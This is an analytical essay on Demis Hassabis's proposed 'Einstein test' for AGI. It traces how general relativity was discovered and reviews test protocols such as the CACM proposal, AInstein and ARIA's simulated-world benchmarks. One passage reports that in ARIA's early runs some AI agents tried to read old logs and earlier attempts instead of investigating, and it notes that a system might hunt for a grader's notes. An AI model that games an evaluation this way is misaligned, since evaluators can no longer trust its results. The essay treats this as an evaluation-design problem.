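Another clue came from a rotating disk. Measuring rods laid around the rim are shortened because they move lengthwise, while rods laid along a diameter move sideways and keep their length. The measured circumference is therefore more than π times the diameter, so Euclid's geometry fails on the disk. By the equivalence principle, the outward force on the disk should count as a kind of gravity, which suggested that gravity and geometry were connected.

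In the summer of 1912 Einstein moved to Zurich, where his former classmate Marcel Grossmann was a professor of geometry. Einstein remembered lectures on curved surfaces from his student days and asked Grossmann for the mathematics of a variable ds². Grossmann found the work of Riemann, Christoffel, Ricci and Levi-Civita in the library. Einstein now had the ten components of the metric in place of the single varying c, and they described both the geometry of spacetime and gravity.

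The idea that gravity consists of a metric is the largest conceptual step missing from the 1911 archive. All the mathematics for it was in print, but nobody had suggested it.

### The wrong equations of 1913

Einstein still had to find the equations for the metric. His research notes from that winter, which survive in the Zurich notebook, show that he wrote down the Ricci tensor almost at once, with Grossmann's name beside it, and labelled part of it the "probable gravitation tensor". This was the right starting point, because setting the Ricci tensor to zero is equivalent to the final theory in empty space. But he and Grossmann gave it up, and Einstein came back to it only in 1915. *Untying the Knot* (Janssen and Renn, 2004) sets out to explain why.

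One reason was that Einstein still assumed, from his 1912 theory, that a weak, unchanging field such as the Sun's would affect only the time part of the metric and leave space flat. If space is flat, the Ricci tensor vanishes only when c varies along a straight line at a constant rate, as it does in an accelerating laboratory. The field around a star does not vary that way, so the equations appeared to contradict Newton's theory where it was known to be right.

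Janssen and Renn (2015) give another reason in *Arch and scaffold*. To compare complicated equations with Newton's, a physicist today chooses convenient coordinates for that one calculation. Einstein treated the choice as a permanent part of the theory, which limited the equations to certain coordinate systems and excluded rotating frames. He could not accept that because he wanted to interpret the forces in a rotating frame as gravity.

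Instead, Einstein started from a term that resembled Newton's equation and added the terms needed to conserve energy and momentum. He had used the same method to repair his theory in 1912. Einstein and Grossmann (1913) published the result that June in *Outline of a Generalized Theory of Relativity*, and historians call it the *Entwurf* theory, after the German for "outline". It has the metric, geodesics and tensors of general relativity. Only the field equations are wrong, and they are restricted to a limited class of coordinate systems.

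Einstein soon persuaded himself that this was unavoidable. He imagined a region without matter, a "hole", and changed the coordinates only inside it. If the field equations are generally covariant, this yields two different metrics for the same distribution of matter. He concluded that such equations could not determine what happens in the hole. He was wrong to think that the two metrics described different physical situations. They agree on every event in which particles meet, which is all that anyone can observe.

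The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström proposed a simpler alternative that kept Minkowski's spacetime and represented gravity by a single quantity. In 1914 Einstein and Adriaan Fokker showed that a version of Nordström's theory could also take a geometric form, with the equation R = κT, where T is a single number computed from the energy and momentum of matter and κ is a constant. The theory was consistent and conserved energy, but under it, gravity would not bend light and Mercury's perihelion would move slightly backwards. No eclipse observation had yet ruled it out.

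### November 1915

Einstein defended the *Entwurf* theory for more than two years. In September 1915 he discovered that a rotating frame did not satisfy its equations, which he had missed in 1913 because of algebraic errors. In October he found that his argument for the uniqueness of the equations was also wrong. He then submitted four papers to the Prussian Academy of Sciences in Berlin on successive Thursdays.

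On 4 November he replaced the equations of 1913 with ones built from part of the Ricci tensor, which he had considered and dropped three years earlier. They held in far more coordinate systems, though still not in all. On 11 November he reached full general covariance with

R_μν = −κT_μν

The minus sign comes from his conventions. To make this work he had to assume that all matter is ultimately electromagnetic, since only then does the quantity T vanish. On 18 November he applied the theory to Mercury and obtained 43 arcseconds per century. On 25 November he dropped the assumption about matter and added one more term:

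R_μν = −κ(T_μν − ½ g_μν T)

This is equivalent to the modern form of the equations.

Historians disagree about what led Einstein back to the Ricci tensor. In his paper of 4 November, he presented its return as a triumph of mathematics. Janssen and Renn think he mainly followed the physics. In their account, he kept the structure of the 1913 theory and changed only the formula for the strength of the gravitational field, which brought him to the equations he had abandoned. They concede that no conclusive evidence shows whether the mathematics or the physics came first. They also argue that he needed both, because the mathematics made the equations hold in enough coordinate systems and the physics ensured that energy was conserved.

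David Hilbert, a leading mathematician in Göttingen, was working on the same problem. Einstein had lectured there on the 1913 theory in the summer of 1915, and the two exchanged letters throughout November. Hilbert presented his own equations on 20 November, five days before Einstein's last paper, and for a long time he appeared to have found them first. But page proofs found in the 1990s show that his original version still restricted the choice of coordinates, as the *Entwurf* theory did, and that he removed the restriction before the paper appeared in March 1916. His lasting contribution was a more elegant derivation, in which the field equations follow from a single quantity, the curvature scalar R.

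### Two calculations

The bending of starlight shows how the theory of 1911 differs from that of 1915. In 1911 Einstein reasoned that light travels more slowly near the Sun, by a factor of 1 − GM/(c²r), where M is the Sun's mass and r the distance from its centre. The side of a light wave nearer the Sun lags behind the other side, so the ray turns towards the Sun. Added up along the whole path of a ray that just grazes the Sun's surface, at radius R, the deflection is

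2GM/(c²R)

For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.477 kilometres and R is about 696,000 kilometres, so the angle is 4.24 × 10⁻⁶ radians, or 0.875 arcseconds. Einstein's paper gives 0.83 because he rounded the angle to 4 × 10⁻⁶ radians before converting it. Johann Soldner had derived nearly the same value in 1801 from Newton's theory by treating light as a stream of particles, so the result does not require relativity.

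In the theory of 1915, space around the Sun is curved as well as time. To a good approximation,

ds² = (1 − 2GM/(c²r)) c²dt² − (1 + 2GM/(c²r)) (dx² + dy² + dz²)

For light, ds is zero. Solving for its speed gives c multiplied by 1 − 2GM/(c²r), so light slows down twice as much as Einstein had assumed in 1911. The deflection doubles to

4GM/(c²R)

or 1.75 arcseconds. Einstein gave the two values as 0.85 and 1.7 in his paper on Mercury. British astronomers confirmed the larger one at the eclipse of 1919.

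For Mercury, general relativity adds a small forward turn to each orbit:

6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²))

Mercury's average distance from the Sun, a, is 57.9 million kilometres (strictly, this is half the long axis of the orbit). Its eccentricity, e, which measures how far the orbit departs from a circle, is 0.2056. With these values the formula gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds, per orbit. Mercury orbits the Sun every 87.97 days, or about 415 times a century, which brings the total to 43 arcseconds per century.

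In the *Entwurf* theory the factor 6π becomes 2.5π, so the advance is 5/12 as large, or 18 arcseconds. Einstein had done this calculation with his friend Michele Besso in June 1913, but they used a value for the Sun's mass that was ten times too large. The mass is squared in their version of the formula, so they got 1,821 arcseconds, which is a hundred times too large. Einstein wrote "independently checked" beside it. Both men later found the error. The formula in the manuscript, which Janssen and Renn derive step by step, gives an advance in the right direction, although Sauer states that Einstein and Besso's result had the wrong sign.

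Einstein kept quiet about the 18-arcsecond result and carried on with the theory for two more years. After he had the right answer, he wrote to Besso that the results differed because the space components of the metric also contribute in the new theory. His old assumption that space stays flat around the Sun had therefore made both predictions wrong.

### Which steps would count as the discovery

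An AI system with the 1911 archive could restate the equivalence principle, the slowing of clocks and the bending of light without discovering anything. If the archive runs to the end of the year, it could also restate the predicted deflection of 0.83 arcseconds. The system could therefore earn credit only for the steps from 1912 onward.

How much the system gains from having the equivalence principle is open to argument. Einstein thought the principle was indispensable. In a 1950 letter to Laue, quoted by Norton, he wrote that without it one could not see why curvature should have anything to do with gravitation, and that "no reasonable person would have hit upon such a thing." If he was right, a system with a 1911 cutoff already has the most important idea. Norton assigns the principle a smaller role in the later work. It conflicted with Einstein's equations in 1912 and again in 1913, and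 each time he weakened the principle and kept the conservation of energy and momentum, which was in any physics textbook of 1911.

Norton's account also suggests that the final step could be much easier for a system that had read everything. Once it represented gravity with the metric, it would need a tensor built from the metric and its first and second rates of change, with the second appearing only linearly. Energy and momentum must also be conserved. These requirements lead almost directly to the left side of Einstein's equations, through the contracted Bianchi identity. Einstein did not know this identity in 1915, but Luigi Bianchi had published the one behind it in 1902. A system that combined Bianchi's result with the metric might avoid the two years Einstein lost, though the idea that gravity is geometry would remain the hard part.

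That idea is not sufficient for a pass, however, as the theories of 1913 to 1915 show.

| Theory | Field equations | Mercury's extra advance (arcseconds per century) | Bending at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Entwurf*, 1913 | Hold only in some coordinate systems | 18 | 0.875 |
| Nordström's theory in Einstein and Fokker's form, 1914 | R = κT | −7 | 0 |
| Einstein, 11 November 1915 | R_μν = −κT_μν | 43 | 1.75 |
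| Einstein, 25 November 1915 | R_μν = −κ(T_μν − ½ g_μν T) | 43 | 1.75 |

A system that produced the *Entwurf* theory from a 1911 archive would narrowly fail the test as Hassabis worded it, because he asked for general relativity and the *Entwurf* theory gives the wrong values for Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight. The result would still be extraordinary, since the theory contains the great conceptual step of 1912 and Norton calls it an "almost complete version" of general relativity. Nordström's theory in its geometric form is further from general relativity, although a grader who looked only for curved spacetime and generally covariant equations might accept it.

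A grader would have to read the equations as well as check the predictions, because the equations of 11 November 1915 give the same 43 arcseconds and 1.75 arcseconds as the final ones. Both predictions concern the empty space around the Sun, where T_μν is zero, so the two sets of equations are the same there. They differ inside matter, where the earlier set works only if all matter is electromagnetic.

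Einstein wrote down the Ricci tensor in his Zurich notebook in the winter of 1912–13, but no historian dates the discovery to that page, because he rejected it. A system that lists the right equation among hundreds of candidates, with no reason to prefer it, has likewise done less than Einstein did in November 1915. It should at least be able to show that its equations reduce to Newton's for weak gravity and slow motion, conserve energy and momentum, and account for Mercury's orbit without adjusting any constant to fit.

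A system taking the test should not have to reproduce Einstein's reasoning. A derivation like Hilbert's would be just as good, and some of what Einstein believed in 1915 was wrong. He thought that general covariance made all motion relative, but it only guarantees that the equations take the same form in all coordinates. Janssen and Renn compare this to redrawing a map, which can turn a curved route into a straight line but does not change which route is shortest. A grader who looked for a match with Einstein's papers would wrongly penalize a system that found the equations of 25 November and explained them better than he did.

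## From a remark to a test that could be run

Hassabis had proposed versions of the Einstein test for at least a year before February 2026, with different dates and target theories, but he never explained how to run one. Three researchers who had the same idea in January 2025 did explain how, and the CACM protocol of May 2026 is a revised version of their procedure.

### Earlier versions of the idea

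The name "Einstein test" did not originate with Hassabis. On 12 January 2025, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld proposed in *The Einstein Test* giving an AI system everything people knew before a great discovery and seeing whether it could make that discovery. Their main example was special relativity.

Hassabis's earliest known statement came eleven days later, in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2025). He said current systems could not invent their own scientific hypotheses, an ability he "always had as a benchmark for AGI". He asked whether a system could invent Go, or come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. He did not say which theory of relativity he meant.

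Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, published a similar idea that March in *The Einstein AI model*. He was replying to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had predicted that AI would fit a century of scientific discovery into five to ten years. Wolf expected "a country of yes-men on servers" instead. He had been an excellent student who could guess what an examiner would ask, and he was shocked to find during his PhD that he was a mediocre researcher. He concluded that discovery can require doubting what every textbook says, as Copernicus did when he proposed that the Earth orbits the Sun. The hardest AI benchmarks of the time, such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, consisted of difficult questions with known answers, so Wolf thought they rewarded the skills of a good student.

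In a postscript, Wolf sketched a different test. Researchers would choose a recent discovery that should be absent from a model's training data, "a modern equivalent of special relativity", and see whether the model began to generate the right questions. This requires no archive of old texts, only an existing model whose knowledge cutoff falls before the discovery. But suitable discoveries are rare. Wolf estimated that paradigm shifts happen once or twice a year, and that they usually win prizes only after everyone has seen their impact. By then, any model trained before the discovery is out of date.

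By April 2025 Hassabis had connected the idea to his definition of AGI. In a TIME interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he said his test was whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had "in the 1900s". The test's difficulty depends on which years he meant. If the information stopped in 1904, the system would have to discover both special and general relativity, but information through the end of 1909 would already include special relativity and the equivalence principle.

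Hassabis specified a year at the All-In Summit that September. He set the cutoff at 1901 and made special relativity the target, according to the transcript (The Singju Post, *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science*, 2025). The 1911 version followed five months later, but by late April 2026 he had returned to 1901. In an interview for the start-up investor Y Combinator, published as *Demis Hassabis*, he now used the name himself, saying he sometimes called it "my Einstein test". He added that "maybe we should just run that test".

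### Special relativity, the papers of 1905 and a new game

Special relativity is probably the easier of the two theories to discover, because it needs little mathematics beyond algebra and several physicists came close to it. By 1901 the literature included James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity, magnetism and light, and reports of Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's failed attempt to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. Hendrik Lorentz had already suggested that moving bodies contract, and in 1904 he published most of the equations of special relativity. But nobody had suggested by 1911 that gravity consists of a metric.

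The earlier cutoff also makes the test harder in two ways. A 1901 archive has less text to train on and contains none of Einstein's own work on relativity, whereas a 1911 archive contains six years of it.

At Y Combinator, Hassabis asked whether a system would come up with what Einstein did in 1905. That includes more than special relativity, since Einstein also published that year on light quanta, the jittering of small particles in a liquid, and the equivalence of mass and energy. The 1901 cutoff is not entirely fair for this larger target, because Einstein's argument for light quanta used a finding that Philipp Lenard published in 1902. Lenard found that brighter light knocks more electrons out of a metal but does not give each one more energy. A system with a 1901 cutoff would lack that result unless it could request the experiment.

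In the Go variant, the system would instead have to invent a game. Hassabis told Y Combinator he would ask for one that has rules you can learn in five minutes, takes many lifetimes to master, is beautiful and fits into an afternoon. He would want the system to return Go. A present-day model could name Go from memory, so the testers would have to remove every trace of the game from its training data. At the All-In Summit he had asked for a new game as elegant as Go. Any current system could attempt that task without special training.

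The answer would then be hard to judge. Programs could play the new game against themselves to measure how long a match lasts and how much room there is to improve. People would still have to decide whether the game is beautiful, and nobody could confirm during the test that it takes a lifetime to master.

Wolf made the same comparison in his essay. He considered AlphaGo's "move 37" against Lee Sedol, which many people cite as proof of machine creativity, to be still a straight-A student's answer to a problem within the rules of Go. The Einstein-level step would be to invent the rules. He repeated this point in June 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

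### What Hassabis left open

Hassabis did not describe any of these versions in enough detail for anyone to run it. He sometimes gave the system all knowledge up to a certain year and sometimes only the information Einstein had. A complete archive would include Eötvös's measurements of falling bodies, for example, which Einstein apparently did not know about in 1911.

He also never specified a prompt. *Improving AGI Evaluation* (Hawkins, 2025) ranks prompts by how much they give away. At the hardest level, the tester names only a general field and asks the system to find and solve problems in it. At the middle level, the tester names a type of problem. At the easiest, the tester names the exact problem and describes what the solution should include. For general relativity, the three prompts might be to solve an important problem in physics, to find a theory of gravity that agrees with special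 relativity, and to find generally covariant equations for a metric that explain Mercury's orbit. The last prompt gives away Einstein's major conceptual step of 1912, which was to represent gravity by a metric.

Hawkins would use the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin as the target and take all training data from before its publication. He chose it because it combined the work of many researchers and required no physical experiments. Einstein also needed no new measurements after 1911 to develop general relativity.

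The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a system finds the theory in one run out of a thousand. The chance that at least one of *n* independent runs succeeds is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each independent run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the right theory, the chance that at least one run produces it is 63% for 1,000 runs and 99.3% for 5,000. Someone would then have to pick the right theory out of thousands of wrong ones. If a physicist who already knows general relativity makes that choice, the system has not shown that it can recognise a good theory.

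Hassabis also did not say whether the system could ask for experiments or who would judge its answer. At Y Combinator, he suggested that today's systems might be able to invent Go if a creative enough person used them, so a tester would need a rule about how much people may help.

### The CACM protocol

The CACM protocol answers many of these questions. Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld published it with the computer scientists David Harel and Peter Stone in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Their article acknowledges similar suggestions by Wolf and by Hassabis, as reported in Perrigo's TIME profile *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame* (2025). The five authors present the protocol as a test of whether AI can produce transformative science, whereas the January 2025 paper presented it as a way to identify candidates for superintelligence.

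The developers submit their system's architecture, specification and training procedure before a committee of experts chooses the discovery, which prevents them from tuning the system to it. Hassabis's version lacks this protection, because anyone preparing for it knows that the target is general relativity and could, for example, design a system to be especially good at the geometry of curved spaces. The protocol is expensive, because the testers have to train the system from scratch for every discovery they choose.

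The committee then collects all knowledge from before the discovery and removes anything later. The system trains on this archive and can consult it again during the test. It may use no other knowledge except simulations of the physical world that the committee provides. The authors warn that keeping later information out will be a significant challenge, and experiments with history-limited models have confirmed this.

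Some discoveries are unsuitable for such a test. Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld required a discovery to have a clear "before" and "after". They had little interest in discoveries that came from luck, such as penicillin, or from exhaustive search, which they illustrated with the periodic table. They preferred physics and mathematics, where experts can prove that two differently worded answers are equivalent.

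Next, the testers describe the problems scientists of the time had not solved, without highlighting the clues that later proved decisive. The 2025 paper assigns historians to work out what questions the discoverers were asking before they knew what they would find. The testers should also avoid implying that a specific answer exists, so that the system remains free to conclude that there is none.

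A prompt can easily give away the answer. In the paper's example for special relativity, the system would be asked to explain time dilation (the slowing of moving clocks) or the behaviour of light. But nobody had observed time dilation before 1905, so it was not an unsolved problem. It is a consequence of special relativity, and mentioning it would tell the system that the assumption Einstein had to question, that time is the same for everyone, is false.

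During the run, a team of experts acts as the system's research assistant. When the system asks for an experiment, the team supplies the result if it was available or obtainable at the time. Otherwise the team replies that the experiment is not feasible with existing techniques, and the system may design its own apparatus or method. If it does, the team must have the experiment carried out. Under the 2025 version, the testers could refuse an experiment that cost far more than the original discovery did.

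This rule could give a system more help than Einstein had. Astronomers in 1911 had the equipment to measure, during an eclipse, how much the Sun bends starlight. Expeditions tried in 1912 and 1914, but bad weather and war stopped them, and Einstein completed general relativity without the measurement. If a system asked for it, the team would presumably have to answer 1.75 arcseconds, which would rule out both the *Entwurf* theory and Nordström's.

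The run ends when the system says it has completed the task, asserts that a wrong answer is correct, or says it cannot find an answer. Einstein would have failed under these rules, because he published the incorrect *Entwurf* theory and stood by it for two years. A fair test of whether a system could discover general relativity would have to let it publish a theory, find the fault and try again.

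To pass, the system must produce a solution that is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or supersedes it. This criterion works well for general relativity, where an answer in Hilbert's form would pass.

The criterion works less well for special relativity. By 1905 Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had the equations that relate the measurements of observers in relative motion:

x′ = γ(x − vt), t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

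Einstein derived the same equations that year. But Lorentz still believed in an ether at rest and treated t′ as a mathematical aid, while Einstein took it to be the time that moving clocks really show. The two theories make the same predictions, so a system that produced Lorentz's version might pass because its equations are equivalent to Einstein's, even though it hadn't made his discovery. The committee would have to decide whether passing also requires Einstein's interpretation.

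### What the protocol leaves undecided

The five authors deliberately leave the technical specifications for historians of science, AI experts and leading scientists in each field to agree on. The unsettled details include limits on time and computing power, how to choose the experts and the discoveries, and how to establish that an answer matches. The authors also do not say how many discoveries, or what kind, a system must reproduce to pass the test as a whole. The 2025 paper called reproducing even one "a remarkable feat" and "say, 5 or 10" extraordinary, but it set no threshold either.

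The 2026 article also differs from the same authors' 2025 paper on near misses. The article presents the all-or-nothing result as a strength, whereas the 2025 paper allowed for a score based on how close a system comes to a measurable quantity, such as an orbit. For general relativity, such a score would be misleading. On Mercury's orbit, the *Entwurf* theory would score only 42%, although it contains most of the final theory, while the flawed equations of 11 November 1915 would get full marks.

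*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) offers another way to give partial credit. In its rediscovery tasks, graders divide the main finding of the hidden paper into several smaller discoveries. Graders could do the same with Einstein's work, crediting the use of a metric even if the field equations were wrong. But they would have to decide how much each step is worth, and historians still disagree about which steps mattered most.

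### Retrospective and prospective tests

The protocol so far is a retrospective test, in which the system has to repeat a discovery that people have already made. The authors also describe a prospective test, in which a system, ideally one that has passed the retrospective test, would receive all current knowledge and try to make a new breakthrough in a chosen field. They expect this to need far more time and resources. They argue for starting with the retrospective test because success on it may be a sign of success on the prospective one.

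Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld planned the prospective stage as a two-part competition. The winners of the retrospective stage would first work on problems in mathematics or physics, where experts can verify a solution. They would then attempt political or biomedical problems, which may have more than one correct answer.

Leakage cannot spoil a prospective test, because nobody has written the answer down. But a failure is hard to interpret, because there is no answer to compare with and the problem may have no solution. Hassabis's proposals include both retrospective tests, such as finding relativity from an old archive, and prospective ones, such as inventing a game as good as Go. At Y Combinator he also asked for a new set of mathematical problems as deep as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. He thought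 coming up with such a set was a level harder than solving one of the Millennium problems.

### Hidden laws in artificial worlds

Testers can also avoid leakage by inventing the world that the system has to explain. Hawkins describes proposals to place an AI system in a simulated world where it must infer the causal principles to survive. No textbook contains those principles, and the designers know exactly what they are. The designers can create thousands of such worlds and measure how often a system succeeds, whereas general relativity provides only one case.

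Zhang reports a related experiment by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues. They took data from many virtual planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, gave it to a model of orbital mechanics, and checked whether the model would find the one law of gravity behind them all. The model produced a different, incorrect law for each system.

An artificial world can be much easier to explain than the real one if the system already knows what form the law takes. Suppose the force between two bodies is proportional to 1/rⁿ, where r is the distance between them, and the designers have secretly set n to 2.5 instead of Newton's 2. Doubling the distance then divides the force by 2^2.5, or about 5.7, so a system can calculate n from two measurements. This only changes a number in Newton's formula, whereas Einstein replaced the force with curved spacetime. A comparable artificial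 world would need a law that the system could not reach by adjusting a familiar formula, and the designers would have to think of that law themselves.

### AInstein

*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on recent research, so it needs neither an old archive nor an invented world. An earlier version of the project used landmark discoveries rewritten as puzzles without their technical terms. The revised version uses 1,214 papers accepted by the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference.

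A language model first turns each paper's abstract into a statement of the problem that leaves out the solution. A second model, without internet access, proposes a method, then criticises and revises its own draft. A separate model accepts or rejects it. This usually takes five or six model calls in all. An AI judge then scores the proposal. The success rate is the share of problems with a proposal that the judge rates feasible and complete, and the rediscovery rate is how often a successful proposal matches the published method.

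The best combination of models had a success rate of 74% and a rediscovery rate of 19%, so most of its successful proposals differed from the human solutions. The researchers take this as evidence of problem-solving rather than recall, though they concede that some of the papers may have been public before the models' knowledge cutoffs. They also never carried out the proposals, so "success" means only that a method looked promising.

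To address the possible leakage, a separate study used problems from ICLR 2026, which came after the models were trained. Twenty AI researchers compared the models' proposals with the published solutions without knowing which was which. With ties excluded, they judged the model's proposal better at solving the problem in 73.5% of comparisons and more original in 65%. They saw no significant difference in feasibility. But the researchers often disagreed with one another. Their agreement score was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

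The AI judges disagreed about success too. When Mishra and colleagues replaced the judge with another model, the best system's success rate rose from 74% to 84%, and a weaker system's rose from 44% to 67%. Their rediscovery rates hardly changed, from 19.1% to 17.9% and from 7.7% to 7.8% respectively. The judges agreed much more closely on whether a proposal matched a known answer than on whether it was good. This favours retrospective tests such as the Einstein test over open-ended ones such as inventing a game.

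However, a test that accepts only the published answer would have failed most of the successful proposals in AInstein, because an engineering problem can have many good solutions. This matters less in physics, where a rival theory of gravity has to agree with the same observations of planets and starlight.

The models did worst when the solution came from another field. One problem was how to speed up AI agents that work through a task one step at a time. The published solution borrowed a technique from computer processors, which start on likely next steps before they know whether they will need them. Both models suggested more ordinary improvements, such as storing earlier results for reuse. Einstein's 1912 step also depended on another field, the geometry of curved surfaces.

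## What a pass or a failure would prove

Hassabis called the 1911 exercise "a true test of whether we have a full AGI system", but he did not explain why a system that rediscovered general relativity would have to be one. His reasoning seems to be roughly this:

1. An AGI has every cognitive capability that humans have.
2. Einstein needed one of the rarest of those capabilities to create general relativity.
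3. A system that knows only what people knew in 1911 cannot get the theory by recalling it.
4. So a system that produces the theory from that knowledge has the rare capability.
5. So that system is an AGI.

A system that passed the Einstein test would plausibly share a rare ability with Einstein. But passing would not prove that the system is AGI by Hassabis's definition, because a system can have one human capability and lack others.

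Passing the test would be sufficient for AGI if every system that passed were an AGI, and necessary if every AGI could pass. Either could be true without the other, and commentators differ on which they assume. Zaruko, who thinks Hassabis has found the right test, treats a pass as sufficient: "If it can, we have AGI." The Asia Business Daily attributed the same view to Hassabis. The essayist in 虎嗅网 concludes only that a system that passed would have creativity close to a top scientist's. The essayist draws a stronger conclusion from a failure, that the system is still only a very powerful processor of knowledge.

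### Ways to pass without Einstein's ability

*The Einstein Test*, a critical Substack essay with the same name as the proposal, calls it elegant but "a lookup table wearing a lab coat". A lookup table is a stored list of questions and answers. The description fits a present-day model that has read textbooks on relativity, but not a system with a clean 1911 archive, because only the graders have the answer.

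Keeping the answer from the system takes more than cleaning its training data. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2026) ran a test in which AI agents had to work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds by experiment. In early runs, the agents could see old logs and shared working folders, and some tried to read previous attempts instead of investigating the world. A system taking the Einstein test could similarly look for the answer in files left on the same computer, such as a grader's notes.

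A system with no access to the answer might still find it with little insight, for example through a very large search. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Scientists Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* (2022) describes programs that do this on a small scale. They use symbolic regression, which combines variables and mathematical operations into candidate formulas and keeps those that fit the data well without being too complicated. For decades, researchers got such programs to rediscover textbook laws from clean data sets arranged to make the pattern stand out. The programs later found unknown relationships in real data too, for example in how dark matter clusters.

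A search of this kind would probably not lead to general relativity, because much simpler formulas fit the observations available in 1911. If gravity weakened with distance as 1/r^(2+δ) instead of 1/r², a planet's orbit would turn forward by about πδ radians per revolution. Matching Mercury's unexplained advance of 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit requires a δ of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. The American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed this change in 1894, giving the exponent as 2.00000016. The Moon's motion later ruled his law out, but a program that rewards short formulas would try many more such adjustments before it replaced the force of gravity with curved spacetime.

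A larger search could cover tensor equations as well as simple formulas. But if the designers restrict it to equations built from a metric, they have supplied Einstein's idea of 1912. Without that restriction, the search has to cover an enormous number of theories and needs a way to recognise a good one. A system that managed this might work very differently from Einstein, but that would not matter under Hassabis's definition.

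### Could a specialised system pass?

A system could pass the Einstein test without being an AGI, because it might be superb at theoretical physics and unable to do much else. AI has often developed in this way. Willison (2026) quotes the novelist Robin Sloan, who lists AlphaGo and AlphaFold among landmark systems that their makers trained for one particular purpose. AlphaFold2 earned its makers half a Nobel Prize for its work on proteins, but it cannot hold a conversation, and a system that made a similar advance on gravity could be just as specialized.

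The best reply is that Einstein's work took more than one ability. He kept at the problem for eight years, learned a branch of mathematics he had neglected as a student, persuaded Grossmann to help, and gave up a theory he had defended in print. A system that did all this would have shown long-term planning, continual learning and creativity, the three weak areas Hassabis listed in Bengaluru. General relativity also depends on many parts of physics, so a system that knew only one of them would be unlikely to find it.

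This reply gives a reason to think a very narrow system is unlikely to pass, but it does not show that a system that can do the physics can do everything else. The test does not require a system to understand a joke, notice that a colleague is upset, follow a film or learn a card game from watching others play. It may not even require planning, since a system could find a shorter route than Einstein's, or the testers could divide the work into stages and keep the records.

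Jagged intelligence shows that machines and people find different things hard, so a machine could discover a theory of gravity and still fail at a simple task such as planning a dinner. A defender of the test therefore can't assume that a machine will acquire original science last because it is the hardest thing people do, or that anything able to discover general relativity would already have the easier abilities.

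Passing the Einstein test is not sufficient for AGI in Hassabis's sense, because one discovery, however great, cannot establish the consistency he requires. In *Dædalus* he asked for several inventions and then a search for flaws. His claim in Bengaluru that the test would be a true test of *full* AGI is stronger than his own account supports.

Other tests cover a wider range of abilities. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The judge may raise any subject, so a machine that was only good at physics would soon be identified. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, considers the traditional version unreliable for detecting AGI and proposes a new one, the "Turing-AGI Test". A broad test would catch different failures from the Einstein test, since most people could pass Turing's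 test without ever having had an original scientific idea.

### Almost no human would pass

Critics often complain that the Einstein test would disqualify nearly everyone alive. Few people would conclude that every physicist of 1911 except Einstein lacked general intelligence.

The objection holds only if AGI means the abilities of a typical person. Hassabis measures AGI against everything the human brain has been able to do, which includes Einstein's work.

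In the passage Willison quotes, Sloan thinks AGI has already arrived, because language models do so many things that nobody specifically trained them to do. For him the important word is "general", and a model can be general without being brilliant. He and Hassabis define AGI differently, so no result of the Einstein test could settle their disagreement. They could agree on every fact about a model that failed the test and still disagree about whether it was an AGI.

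Hassabis's definition makes the ability to create something like general relativity necessary for AGI. But the testers observe only whether a system produced the theory in one run, and a system that can produce it may not do so every time. Bastión's *Einstein* points out that two of Einstein's four papers of November 1915 were wrong. A committee that took the second as his final answer would have failed him two weeks before he finished.

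A failure is also ambiguous because the system that takes the test is not the one people use. Developers have to train it from scratch on old text, and far less of that exists than of modern text. The system might fail because it lacks creativity or because it had too little text to learn to reason well. To tell which, testers would need to check how well it solves ordinary physics problems from 1911. If it cannot solve the exercises in a textbook of the period, its failure on Einstein's problem is weak evidence about what the same design could do with more data.

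If a system finds general relativity despite being trained on a small archive, a version with the same design and a modern archive will probably be at least as capable. A pass would therefore be indirect evidence about the modern version, which is the one people would argue about calling an AGI and which the test never examines directly.

### One success, chosen in hindsight

Hassabis chose general relativity because everyone knows it succeeded. Physicists in 1911 had to choose among many research programmes, most of which led nowhere, without knowing which would succeed. A tester who builds a test around the successful one removes much of the uncertainty Einstein faced.

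Hindsight can affect the evidence a system is given as well as the discovery it is asked to make. Someone who assembles an archive with relativity in mind may take more care over papers on Mercury and falling bodies than over papers on the ether. Quanta Magazine describes programs that could find a textbook law once somebody had prepared the right measurements, which shows how much this can help. A complete archive avoids the problem, and the CACM protocol also hides the choice of discovery from the developers until they have submitted their system.

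One discovery is also a very small sample. Suppose a system has a fixed chance *p* of reproducing a great discovery, and it reproduces the only one it tries. The standard 95% lower confidence bound on *p* is then 0.05, so the success is compatible with a system that would fail 19 times out of 20. If it reproduced ten different discoveries out of ten, the lower bound would rise to about 0.74, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05.

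ARIA's simulated worlds are one answer to this problem. Its Albert Benchmark gives each model three attempts in each of several worlds and scores the best attempt in each world. Its Alloy Benchmark gives each configuration 50 attempts, which lets the researchers see how much the results vary and how attempts go wrong. A best-of-three score makes a model look more dependable than it is, because a model that finds the rules in 30% of its attempts will find them at least once in three tries about 66% of the time. With 50 attempts, its measured success rate would usually fall within about 13 percentage points of the true 30%.

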